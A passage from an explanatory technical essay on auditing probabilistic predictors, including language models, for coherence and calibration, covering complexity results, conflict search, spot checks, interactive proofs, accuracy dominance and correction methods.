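A coherent list of answers always has a short proof of its coherence, because a distribution needs at most n + 1 atoms with positive weight to yield n stated probabilities. For 200 answers, the proof is a list of at most 201 atoms and their weights. Such a list is hard to find, but once someone provides it, the auditor can check it by addition.

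Incoherence may have no short proof. A Dutch book has to make a profit on every atom. This is easy to confirm for three events, which have at most eight atoms, but 200 events may have 2²⁰⁰.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many useful question sets are much easier. Twenty thresholds for one quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, have only 21 atoms, because a rate that exceeds one threshold also exceeds all the lower ones.

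### Conditional probabilities computed on demand

A predictor can contradict itself without stating any unconditional probability. Suppose it gives these four answers about a patient:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| P(cough given flu) | 0.6 |
| P(cough given no flu) | 0.2 |
| P(flu given cough) | 0.3 |
| P(flu given no cough) | 0.3 |

According to the first two answers, the odds of a cough are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 with flu and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 without it, so flu multiplies the odds by 6. According to the last two, a cough leaves the odds of flu unchanged, so it multiplies them by 1. In any joint distribution these two odds ratios are equal, because both reduce to

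P(flu and cough) × P(neither) / (P(flu only) × P(cough only)).

The answers are therefore incoherent however common flu and coughs are. For example, if half of the patients had flu, the last two answers would have to be 0.75 and 0.33 to be consistent with the first two. This test uses only the four conditional answers, while the Bayes' rule check also needs P(flu) and P(cough).

In *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, Emerson (2026) applies the same test to predictors with far too many possible answers to list. Let x be a patient's record of 50 symptoms, each present or absent, and y a record of 50 diagnoses. The predictor computes p(x given y) or p(y given x) on request instead of storing a table of answers. Emerson represents it as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Circuits that can also pick the larger of two numbers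 can imitate many neural networks.

For any two values of x and any two values of y, the four-point test requires

p(x₁|y₁) p(y₁|x₂) p(x₂|y₂) p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) p(x₁|y₂) p(y₂|x₂) p(x₂|y₁).

In the flu example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0168 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1008, which is six times as large.

If all the probabilities are above zero, a joint distribution exists exactly when every four-point test passes. Emerson's proof fixes one reference value of x and one of y and builds the joint distribution from the answers around them, so the tests that include both reference values are enough. There are about a million of these tests with ten symptoms and ten diagnoses, and about 10³⁰ with fifty of each.

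Emerson proves that this problem is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, since anyone can confirm a violation from eight probabilities, but showing that no violation exists may require an impossibly long search. Emerson's proof builds a predictor from a logical formula about x. The predictor treats all values of y as equally likely where the formula is true, and makes one value twice as likely as each of the others where it is false. If the formula is false for only one of the 2⁵⁰ values of x, finding the predictor's fault is as hard as finding that value. The difficulty remains even when the tester has the complete circuit, as Emerson's result assumes.

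Probabilities of zero make the problem harder still. Emerson gives an example with three values of x and three of y, in which only six of the nine combinations are possible. Every four-point test on two different values of x and two of y passes, because both sides are zero. But the six possible combinations form a loop. At three of the steps around it, the next combination must be as likely as the one before, and at the other three it must be half as likely. After six steps, the starting combination would have to be one-eighth as likely as itself, which is impossible.

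With longer lists, a loop can have exponentially many steps, so even a violation may have no short proof. Emerson shows that this version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time.

Even if a joint distribution exists, it may be impossible to write down. In another of Emerson's examples, the possible combinations form a chain, each half as likely as the one before. With ten yes-or-no entries in x and ten in y, the chain has 2,047 combinations, and the smallest probability has a denominator of more than 600 digits. An auditor therefore can't always demand the full distribution as proof of coherence.

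If the usual beliefs about these problem classes are correct, these results rule out a fast method that works for every predictor. They don't show that ordinary predictors have such hidden faults. They also concern exact equality, and a model that rounds its answers will fail an exact test almost everywhere. The auditor can instead measure the difference between the logarithms of the two odds ratios (about 1.8 in the flu example) and compare it with the noise.

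### Finding a conflict in a large set

An auditor who suspects a contradiction somewhere in 100 answers could test every group of three, but there are 161,700 such groups, and 75 million groups of five. If a conflict can involve any number of answers, the number of groups to test can grow exponentially. Thirty answers form 155 million groups of 15, and a judge that can assess at most 15 answers at a time may have to examine all of these groups to rule out a conflict of that size.

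He and colleagues work on this problem for factual claims that software collects from many documents. They use a language model as the judge and ask it whether a group of claims is consistent. The judge makes mistakes and may become less reliable as groups grow. Their method, called QXR, divides the set to find the claims responsible:

1. Ask the judge about the whole set. If it is inconsistent, split it into two halves.
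2. If one half is inconsistent by itself, continue with that half.
3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each. Keep one half fixed and reduce the other to the claims that the contradiction needs. Then keep those claims fixed and reduce the first half in the same way.
4. Remove a small set of claims that breaks every conflict found so far, and repeat until the judge finds no more.

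The three answers of 0.8 about rain need step 3, because any split puts one answer in one group and two in the other, and each group is coherent on its own.

With a perfect judge, the number of queries needed to find a conflict among k of N claims is roughly proportional to k × log N. Finding a conflict among three of a hundred claims would probably take a few dozen queries.

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions, comparing it with asking the same model once for the largest consistent subset. On sets built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims when asked once and 96% with QXR. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept slightly more of the valid claims when asked once (98%) than with QXR (96%).

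The large improvement on the VitaminC sets is evidence that QXR avoids deleting valid claims unnecessarily. But each planted contradiction in those sets involves only two claims, so the result is little evidence of how QXR handles conflicts among many claims.

An auditor of probabilities can use the same search, with the linear program in place of the language model, if the relations between the questions are known. The program gives the correct verdict for any group whose atoms it can list. A language model that errs independently on 5% of queries has only a 36% chance of getting twenty queries right. The language model can still suggest which distant questions may be related, and the program can then test them.

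### Random spot checks

If there are too many checks to run, the auditor can run a random sample of them. A predictor that fails 1% of checks has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, of passing 300 independent ones. If a predictor passes all 300, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 passes with no failures. If 3 of the 300 checks fail, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

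The calculation assumes independent checks, so the auditor should count each family of related questions only once. The limit applies only to the kind of check sampled. A predictor that answers 0.8 for every pair of cities will pass all 300 checks on single pairs, even though its answers for every group of three cities are incoherent. So some of the sampled checks should test larger groups that contain loops.

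A random sample can also miss failures on rare questions. Suppose one check in 10,000 concerns a dam failure, and the predictor fails all of these checks. They add only 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate, and a sample of 300 checks has a 97% chance of including none of them. If dam failures matter to the user, the auditor can draw a separate sample of 300 checks from that category.

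No random sample can usefully limit how bad a contradiction someone could find by choosing the questions deliberately. A trader looking for prices to exploit will search for the predictor's worst contradictions, however rare they are. The fault in Emerson's construction can occur at just one of 2⁵⁰ values of x, so 300 random tests would almost certainly miss it.

### Challenging the predictor to support an answer

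A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is sound. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about accuracy and proposes training models to prove each answer correct through an interactive proof.

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, and each question can depend on the prover's earlier replies. Course slides from MIT list three requirements:

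- **Completeness:** an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.
- **Efficiency:** the verifier does much less work than the prover.

Computer scientists showed in 1990 that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, including probabilistic satisfiability and both of Emerson's problems. In principle, an auditor could therefore confirm the coherence of a set of answers that the auditor couldn't test alone. The prover would still have to solve the problem, which may take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

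The standard protocol breaks a long sum into small challenges. Suppose the prover claims that the weights of 2⁵⁰ atoms add up to 1. It splits this total into the part where the first event occurs and the part where it doesn't. The verifier checks that the two parts add up to the total, chooses one, and asks the prover to split it by the next event. After fifty rounds, one atom remains, and the verifier can check its weight directly.

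If the total is false, at least one of its two parts must be false too, but a verifier who picks parts at random could easily pick a true one and miss the error. The protocol avoids this by turning the sum into a polynomial, which lets the verifier choose from a huge range of numbers instead of just two parts. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always leads to another false claim in the next round, and the verifier detects it in the last check.

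That last check requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate, and no such formula exists for whether a dam will fail. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult an oracle, a source whose workings the verifier cannot see, such as human judgment or the web. Earlier research had shown that no interactive proof works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. The ring of switches is an example because changing any one claim reverses the verdict.

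Chen and colleagues construct proofs for robust computations, whose results don't change when a small share of the oracle's answers is wrong. If that share is 1%, their most efficient protocol for such computations needs on the order of a hundred oracle queries, however long the computation is. Their protocols make the prover commit to its record of the oracle's answers before the challenges begin, so it can't change the answers to suit the challenges.

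An auditor could use the same idea on a predictor that answers by averaging over many cases. For example, the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) can average over a small set of possible explanations. Suppose a predictor gives a port a 30% chance of closing next winter and supports this with 1,000 equally weighted scenarios, each with its own probability of closure. The auditor records all the numbers, checks that the scenario probabilities average to 30%, and then asks the predictor about 60 randomly chosen scenarios in new sessions.

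To move the average by 0.05, the predictor has to misstate at least 50 of the 1,000 probabilities, since none can be wrong by more than 1. The 60 challenges then have about a 95% chance of including at least one misstated probability. If the predictor instead shifts every probability by 0.05, the auditor has to distinguish that shift from normal variation between sessions.

This procedure would give the auditor evidence about one answer, which random checks across many topics can't provide. But the evidence is only about whether the 30% follows from the predictor's answers about the scenarios. The scenarios may still be a poor guide to what will happen at the port.

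Models can learn to prove their answers in at least one simple setting. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports an experiment in which a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, found the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. With ordinary training, it answered 99.8% correctly but offered no proofs. After learning from records of accepted proofs, it answered 98.8% correctly but proved only 60.3%. With annotated records, it answered 98.6% correctly and proved 96.7%. Arithmetic is a favourable case because the verifier can check the answer by calculation, whereas nobody has an equivalent proof procedure for most forecasts.

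Human verifiers may also reject true claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a discussion between a person and a language model counts as an interactive proof, though it treats the person as an algorithm. It multiplies factors from each round to get the minimum chance that the verifier accepts a true claim, and examines how effort, cognitive load and expertise affect those factors. If each round contributes 0.95, ten rounds guarantee only about a 60% chance of acceptance, so a predictor with a sound answer could often fail to convince a tired reviewer.

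## What a pass and a failure show about accuracy and calibration

Before anyone knows the outcomes, a coherence audit can prove that a predictor has made a mistake, but a predictor that passes may still be wrong.

### What a failure proves

If the linear program finds a maximum gap of 0.05, every probability distribution differs from at least one of the answers by 0.05 or more. That includes the correct distribution, whatever it is, so at least one answer is wrong by at least 0.05.

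A failed coherence check shows that at least one probability is wrong, but not which one or by how much. The errors may be much larger than the inconsistency. Suppose a predictor gives P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.4, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. If the correct probability of A is 0.65, both answers are off by 0.05. If it is 0.6, only the answer for A is wrong, and if it is 0.7, only the answer for not A is wrong. If it is 0.2, the answers are off by 0.5 and 0.4.

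The proof also depends on the auditor stating the relations correctly. Suppose a customer's message can be a complaint, a question or praise, but the auditor's list of atoms leaves out praise. A predictor that gives 0.5 to a complaint and 0.3 to a question is coherent, since 0.2 remains for praise. But the program requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, so it reports a gap of 0.1. Kato simulated a similar mistake with a coherent and calibrated predictor, and the audit wrongly found the predictor miscalibrated.

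Listing an outcome that can't occur is a safer mistake than omitting one that can. The extra outcome allows more distributions, so the test is more lenient and may miss a fault, but any failure it finds is still real. An auditor who is unsure whether an outcome is possible should therefore list it.

### What a pass proves

A pass on the complete test proves that at least one distribution fits all the answers, within the tolerance. Andrews points out that no other coherence check can then reject the same answers. Every law of probability holds for every distribution, so it also holds for any answers that a distribution could have produced.

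Andrews's argument rests on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem covers probabilities, and Afriat's covers spending. Afriat's theorem states that a shopper's choices at different prices satisfy a certain axiom exactly when they maximise some utility function. Both theorems guarantee that an explanation exists but not that it is a good one. Andrews notes that a system could satisfy all the axioms with terrible beliefs and goals.

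Passing one consistency test is also little evidence that a model will pass another. In an experiment by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5's spending choices scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency. But in Fluri and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated consistency on about half of the negation pairs. The spending test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few ways for the choices to conflict.

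A pass covers only the answers that the auditor collected, so a new question or prompt can still reveal a contradiction. Andrews recommends assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. A model that passes in one role could therefore still fail in another, and a disagreement between roles isn't necessarily a fault.

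A pass also does not identify a single probability distribution. If a predictor gives rain in Boston a probability of 0.5 and rain in New York 0.4, the probability of rain in both cities could be anything from 0 to 0.4. An insurer who needs that number has to ask the predictor for it, and the new answer may be incoherent with the earlier ones.

### Why a pass does not establish truth

Every probability distribution passes the audit, however inaccurate it is. Suppose a predictor forecasts rain well, and we make a second predictor by swapping its probabilities for rain and dry weather, so that 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry become 0.1 and 0.9. Each set of swapped answers is coherent exactly when the original set is, so the two predictors always get the same audit result. But if it rains after that forecast, the first predictor's squared error for rain is 0.01 and the second's is 0.81.

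Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, distinguishes coherence from calibration using two distributions: the one the forecaster uses to form its probabilities and the one that governs what happens. Coherence concerns only the forecaster's distribution. Calibration depends on the distribution that governs events and on which cases count as repetitions of each other. Lu therefore treats calibration as a property of a predictor and its environment together.

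The same answers can therefore be calibrated one year and miscalibrated the next. Suppose a predictor correctly gives a certain kind of invoice a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Criminals then start to imitate such invoices, and the true rate rises to 20%. If the predictor keeps answering 5% for fraud and 95% for no fraud, it remains coherent. Kato notes that an audit without outcomes cannot detect this kind of change, because the answers have not changed.

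### The guaranteed cost of incoherence

Incoherence makes a forecast less accurate by an amount that an auditor can calculate in advance. Here, a forecast's penalty is the sum of its squared errors, calculated as for the Brier score. The table compares the incoherent pair (0.7, 0.4) with several coherent ones.

| P(A) and P(not A) | Penalty if A occurs | Penalty if A does not occur |
|---|---|---|
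| 0.70 and 0.40 (incoherent) | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.805 | 0.005 |

Moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the penalty by 0.005 whichever outcome occurs. The effect of changing only one of the two answers depends on the outcome. For example, moving to 0.70 and 0.30 lowers the penalty if A occurs but raises it if A doesn't.

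*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the general result, known as accuracy dominance, that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case, and that no coherent forecast has such an alternative. De Finetti began this line of work in 1974 using squared error, and the paper extends it to all continuous proper scoring rules.

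A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person expects 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.47 for saying 65%.

The theorem doesn't hold for absolute error. Under that rule, the pair (0.7, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.7 if A occurs and 1.3 if it doesn't, for a total of 2. The two penalties of any coherent pair also total 2, so no coherent pair can do better in both cases.

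In an example adapted from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives a bill a 95% chance of passing parliament by June but only a 55% chance of passing by September. These probabilities are incoherent because a bill that passes by June has also passed by September. The nearest coherent forecast gives 75% to both. Its penalty is lower than the original forecast's by 0.48 if the bill passes between June and September, and by 0.08 otherwise.

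The proof for squared error uses the solid of coherent forecasts from the first section, whose corners are the possible outcomes. The penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the corner that turns out to be true. Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the nearest coherent forecast and v any corner. The lines from g to f and from g to v meet at a right angle or a wider one, so

|f − v|² ≥ |g − v|² + |f − g|².

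The forecast g is therefore closer than f to every corner, and its penalty is lower by at least |f − g|². For other proper scoring rules, the same argument uses a different measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence.

The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is continuous and that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual answers. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that later work removed the second assumption. Pruss also replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition can't be weakened further.

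Accuracy dominance compares an incoherent forecast with only one particular coherent forecast. The forecast in the last row of the table is coherent, but if A occurs, its penalty is about seven times that of the incoherent pair. So a user choosing between two predictors can't conclude that the coherent one is more accurate.

The guaranteed improvement is also usually small. If the maximum gap is t, the guaranteed reduction in average squared error per answer from switching to the nearest coherent forecast is at most t². For a gap of 0.01, that is 0.0001. The models in the stock-return experiment had average squared errors of about 0.2, so the guaranteed improvement would be at most 0.05%. If coherent models turn out to be much more accurate than incoherent ones, this improvement can explain only a little of the difference.

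### Whether coherent models are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence predicts accuracy across eight language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They prompted the models with and without chain of thought, in which a model is asked to reason in writing before it answers.

They measured accuracy on two sets of questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study but fell after the models' training data ended:

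- 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which resolved between May and mid-August 2024.
- 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles, which resolved in July and August 2024. Questions taken from news reports usually resolve to yes, so the model also changed names and other details to produce more that resolve to no. The recorded outcomes came from an automated web search and were wrong in less than 5% of the cases that the researchers examined.

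For each of the ten checks, every forecaster except o1-preview answered 200 sets of related questions built from the forecasting sites and 300 built from the news. Because of its cost, o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check. The researchers then excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50%, because very weak forecasters would have made the correlation look stronger than it is among useful ones.

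The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's average incoherence and its Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Logarithmic score, forecasting sites | Logarithmic score, news | Frequentist metric, forecasting sites | Frequentist metric, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
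| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Conjunction with disjunction | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Split disjunction | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chain rule | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
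| **All checks together** | **0.62** | **0.49** | **0.85** | **0.66** |

Only the conjunction, conditional probability and chain rule checks had a correlation above 0.5 in all four columns. Negation, the simplest and most popular check, had a correlation of at least 0.6 on the forecasting sites but a negative correlation on the news questions.

One possible reason for the difference is that a model can pass some checks by being cautious. A constant answer of 50% fails three of the checks (the split disjunction, conditional probability and the chain rule), and these three have the highest correlations on the news questions under the logarithmic score. They may be better indicators of accuracy because cautious answers don't satisfy them.

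The correlations are uncertain because they are based on at most 16 forecasters, made up of eight models with two prompting styles each. If 15 remained after the exclusions, the 95% interval around the highest correlation, 0.92, would run from about 0.77 to 0.97. The interval around 0.49, the overall correlation for the news questions under the logarithmic score, would run from about −0.03 to 0.80. The real uncertainty is greater because results from the same model under two prompting styles aren't independent. The 0.92 is also likely to be partly luck, since it is the highest of 40 correlations.

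Memorization could explain part of the 0.91 rank correlation in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return experiment. Some of the models tested may have training data that extends past the dates they had to forecast, and a model that has memorized an outcome is both accurate and coherent about it.

### General capability and changes within one model

Better models may be better at both forecasting and arithmetic, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for incoherence measured with the logarithmic score.

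With so few forecasters, the difference between 0.62 and 0.55 means little. The frequentist metric, at 0.85 and 0.66, does better against MMLU. But MMLU is only one measure of capability, and a model can do well on it while lacking recent news that would help it forecast. The results suggest that incoherence carries some information about accuracy that an academic test doesn't, but they don't rule out a common cause.

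A stronger test is to make one model more coherent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini by adjusting its answers to agree better with its answers to related questions. This made the model more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its forecasting accuracy or its results on other checks.

The accuracy dominance theorem concerns the total penalty for a set of answers, so a correction can still make one of those answers less accurate. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.4 to not A, and the correction replaces these with 0.65 and 0.35. If A occurs, the squared error for A rises from 0.09 to 0.1225, while the error for not A falls from 0.16 to 0.1225. The total falls, but a user who asked only about A gets a worse forecast.

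Paraphrase consistency may be an especially poor guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues cite a study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between the two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it however the question is worded.

An auditor can therefore use coherence to help decide which models to examine first, especially if the audit includes conditional probabilities. To make the final choice, the auditor needs questions with known outcomes from the same subject. Even a few such questions can help the auditor check whether the more coherent models are also more accurate there.

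### Refuting calibration without outcomes

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Kato shows that an auditor can sometimes prove a predictor is miscalibrated without knowing the outcomes, if it has answered the same questions about many inputs, such as thousands of news articles.

If a predictor's answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event it asks about. Frequencies always obey the probability axioms. So if the average answers to a set of questions are incoherent, the answers to at least one of those questions are miscalibrated.

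Suppose a predictor's answers average 0.8 for "Is this message a complaint?" and 0.8 for "Is this message something other than a complaint?". The two frequencies must add up to 1, but the averages add up to 1.6, so the calibration errors of the two questions average at least 0.3, whatever the messages contain. Similarly, Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, so the calibration errors of those three questions average at least 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047, apart from sampling error.

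The auditor has to test the averages because individual answers can be incoherent without being miscalibrated. In Kato's counterexample from the first section, each pair of answers is 0.25 away from coherence, but the true calibration error is zero.

Jev's documentation describes the model as calibrated, but an earlier version of the documentation showed a question and its negation with probabilities that added up to 1.19. That version also advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic identities. Kato explains that these statements are compatible, because a single incoherent pair doesn't refute calibration.

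Even when the answers are miscalibrated, the average distance from coherence can overstate the error. Kato gives an example with four equally common cases:

| Case | P(A) | P(not A) | Sum | Distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 |

The average distance is 0.1875. But suppose that A occurs only in cases 2 and 4. The answers about A are then perfect. The answer of 0.50 for not A is also calibrated, because not A happens in one of the two cases given that answer. The answers of 0.75 and 0.25 are each miscalibrated by 0.25. They make up half of the answers about not A, so that question's calibration error is 0.125, and the average over both questions is 0.0625.

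Kato proves that no other pattern of outcomes gives a lower average. The auditor can therefore claim a calibration error of at least 0.0625 without seeing any outcomes. An auditor who reports 0.1875 claims three times as much error as they can prove from the answers. Comparing the two average answers would not prove any calibration error in this example, since both averages are 0.5.

We can also explain the figure of 0.0625 with bets. The bettor may set the stake on each question using only the answer to that question. In case 3, buying both tickets costs 0.75 and pays 1, and in case 4, selling both earns 1.25 and pays out 1. In cases 1 and 2, the bettor would profit by buying not A in one and selling it in the other. But the answer for not A is 0.50 in both, so the bettor can't tell whether to buy or sell and doesn't bet on it.

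### Certificates that survive rounding

A bound of this kind can change abruptly when the answers change slightly. Suppose a predictor gives (0, 0.499) in half of all cases and (1, 0.501) in the other half. The two cases can be told apart by the answer for not A, so that answer should have been close to 0 or 1. The smallest possible average calibration error is 0.2505. If the auditor rounds the answers to two decimals, both answers for not A become 0.50, and the bound falls to zero.

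Kato avoids this problem by limiting how quickly the bettor's stake can change as the answer changes. This bound is lower, but small changes in the answers can't make it jump. It is above zero whenever the unrestricted bound is. Kato calls such a bound a certificate and shows how to compute one from a stream of inputs. The certificate stays valid no matter when the auditor stops.

In the main experiment, Kato tested four predictors: Jev, two small open-weight models (Eikos-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, on which Eikos is based) and DeBERTa, an older text classifier. The predictors sorted texts from AG News, which has four news topics, and DBpedia-14, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entries. For each text, they chose among all the labels and also answered separate questions, such as whether the text was about sport and whether it was not. Kato registered the analysis before collecting its data.

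The table compares the main certificates with a simpler method that uses only the average answers. Each number is a lower bound on the average calibration error.

| Predictor and dataset | Texts | Main certificate | Average answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, AG News | 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Eikos, AG News | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5, AG News | 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.186 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.061 |
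| Eikos, DBpedia-14 | 2,000 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3.5, DBpedia-14 | 5,000 | 0.194 | 0.197 |
| DeBERTa, DBpedia-14 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

All seven main certificates were above zero, and they hold jointly with 95% confidence. They first rose above zero after 170 to 1,580 texts. Kato collected no main data for Jev on DBpedia-14 because a 200-text pilot didn't meet the criterion set in advance. The results refute the claim that Jev is calibrated on the AG News questions, a claim that its single incoherent pair could not refute.

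Kato also estimated the calibration errors from the correct labels. The certificates ranged from about half to nine-tenths of those estimates, so in these tests the auditor could detect much of the miscalibration without outcomes. The simpler method did about as well as the main one. An auditor with thousands of inputs can therefore start by averaging the answers to each question and testing the averages with the linear program, as long as the result includes a confidence interval.

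The certificates have three important limits:

- **They don't identify the miscalibrated question.** A positive certificate proves that at least one question has a calibration error of that size or more. Kato proves that, for any single question whose answer isn't certain in advance, some pattern of outcomes would make its answers calibrated and put all the error on the others.
- **A certificate of zero proves nothing.** Suppose that a predictor picks a random face of a fair die before each roll and gives it an 83% chance when asked to choose among the six faces. Asked about each face separately, it answers one in six. The 83% is far too high, but the bound is zero, because the picked face could have come up 83% of the time as far as the answers show.
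- **They need many comparable inputs.** The method assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the same source. It suits a system that sorts thousands of messages better than one that answers a few unrelated questions about next year's elections.

### A model statement of the result

A useful summary of an audit identifies the predictor, the questions, the protocol and the tolerance, and separates the result from what it implies. A summary such as "the model passed 98.5% of our checks, so its forecasts are reliable" omits almost all of this information, and its conclusion doesn't follow from the result. Any claim about calibration should also follow Lu's advice and specify which cases count as repetitions and what the auditor assumes will stay the same.

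The following example describes an imaginary audit of an imaginary predictor that passed:

> From 7 to 11 September 2026, the auditor tested Forecaster 2.1, build 418, through its public interface with the default settings and no web search. The test used 200 families of 14 questions, each family about one economic figure due in 2027, such as Canada's inflation rate in March, drawn at random from a list of 3,000. A program divided each figure's possible values into four ranges and wrote a question for every combination of ranges except the empty one and the one that covers all four. The auditor asked each question in a new session, in three wordings, five times per wording, and the predictor gave all 42,000 answers to four decimals. The full prompts and answers are in the annex. For each repetition of a family, the auditor computed the maximum gap, which is the largest change to any single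 answer needed to reach the nearest coherent answers, and then averaged the 15 results. The auditor had set a tolerance of 0.02 per family before the test. Rounding can cause a gap of at most 0.00005, and a pilot on other questions put the gap from random variation at about 0.004. A pass required 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of families exceed the tolerance. The predictor passed, with 197 families within the tolerance and three with gaps of 0.024, 0.031 and 0.058. With 95% confidence, fewer than 4% of the families on the list would exceed the tolerance under the same protocol. For each of the 197 families, at least one probability distribution lies within 0.02 of the predictor's average answers. In each of the other three, the answers contradict one another by more than the tolerance, and the audit does not show which of them are wrong. The auditor does not claim that the forecasts are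 accurate or calibrated, since none of the outcomes was available. The result does not cover contradictions between different families, other subjects, prompts with additional text, several questions in one session, or any other version of the predictor.

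## Training or correcting a predictor to be coherent

When a predictor fails an audit, its operator can correct its answers afterwards, change how the software asks the questions, or retrain the model. Each repair creates a new system that needs its own audit, and passing that audit can mean less than passing the first one would have.

### Replacing the answers

The simplest repair leaves the model unchanged. The software collects the model's answers to a set of related questions, finds the coherent list closest to them in Euclidean distance, and shows the user that list instead. For example, it replaces 0.7 and 0.4 for an event and its negation with 0.65 and 0.35, which lowers the total squared error whether or not the event occurs.

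A second audit of the same questions will then always pass, apart from rounding, because the software enforces the relations that the auditor checks. The pass shows that the software works but gives no evidence about the model. The operator should therefore keep the original answers so the auditor can test them too.

This repair also makes mistakes in the stated relations more harmful. Suppose again that a message can be a complaint, a question or praise, but the list of atoms leaves out praise. The software then changes correct answers of 0.5 for a complaint and 0.3 for a question to 0.6 and 0.4.

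Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried the repair on a small language model's answers to 206 pairs of factual statements. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs made of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for paraphrases. The fall is consistent with the theorem about squared error. Suppose the model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another, and the software replaces both with 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but neither probability is now above 0.5.

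### Correcting one question at a time

A service that receives single questions has no list to correct. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that creates the related questions itself:

1. It takes the user's question and generates one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It puts each question to the base forecaster separately.
3. It moves the answers to the coherent prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit under the logarithmic market rule.
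4. It returns the corrected answer to the user's question.

The result can still be incoherent, because the system uses a different set of related questions for each question. Suppose the base forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines the first two answers into about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two into about 0.65 for the paraphrase.

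Applying the system to its own corrected answers can reduce this problem. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers settle on values strictly between 0 and 1 over repeated rounds, the incoherence on that check shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the system generates the same related questions each time. Negation suits the method because negating a question twice gives roughly the original question.

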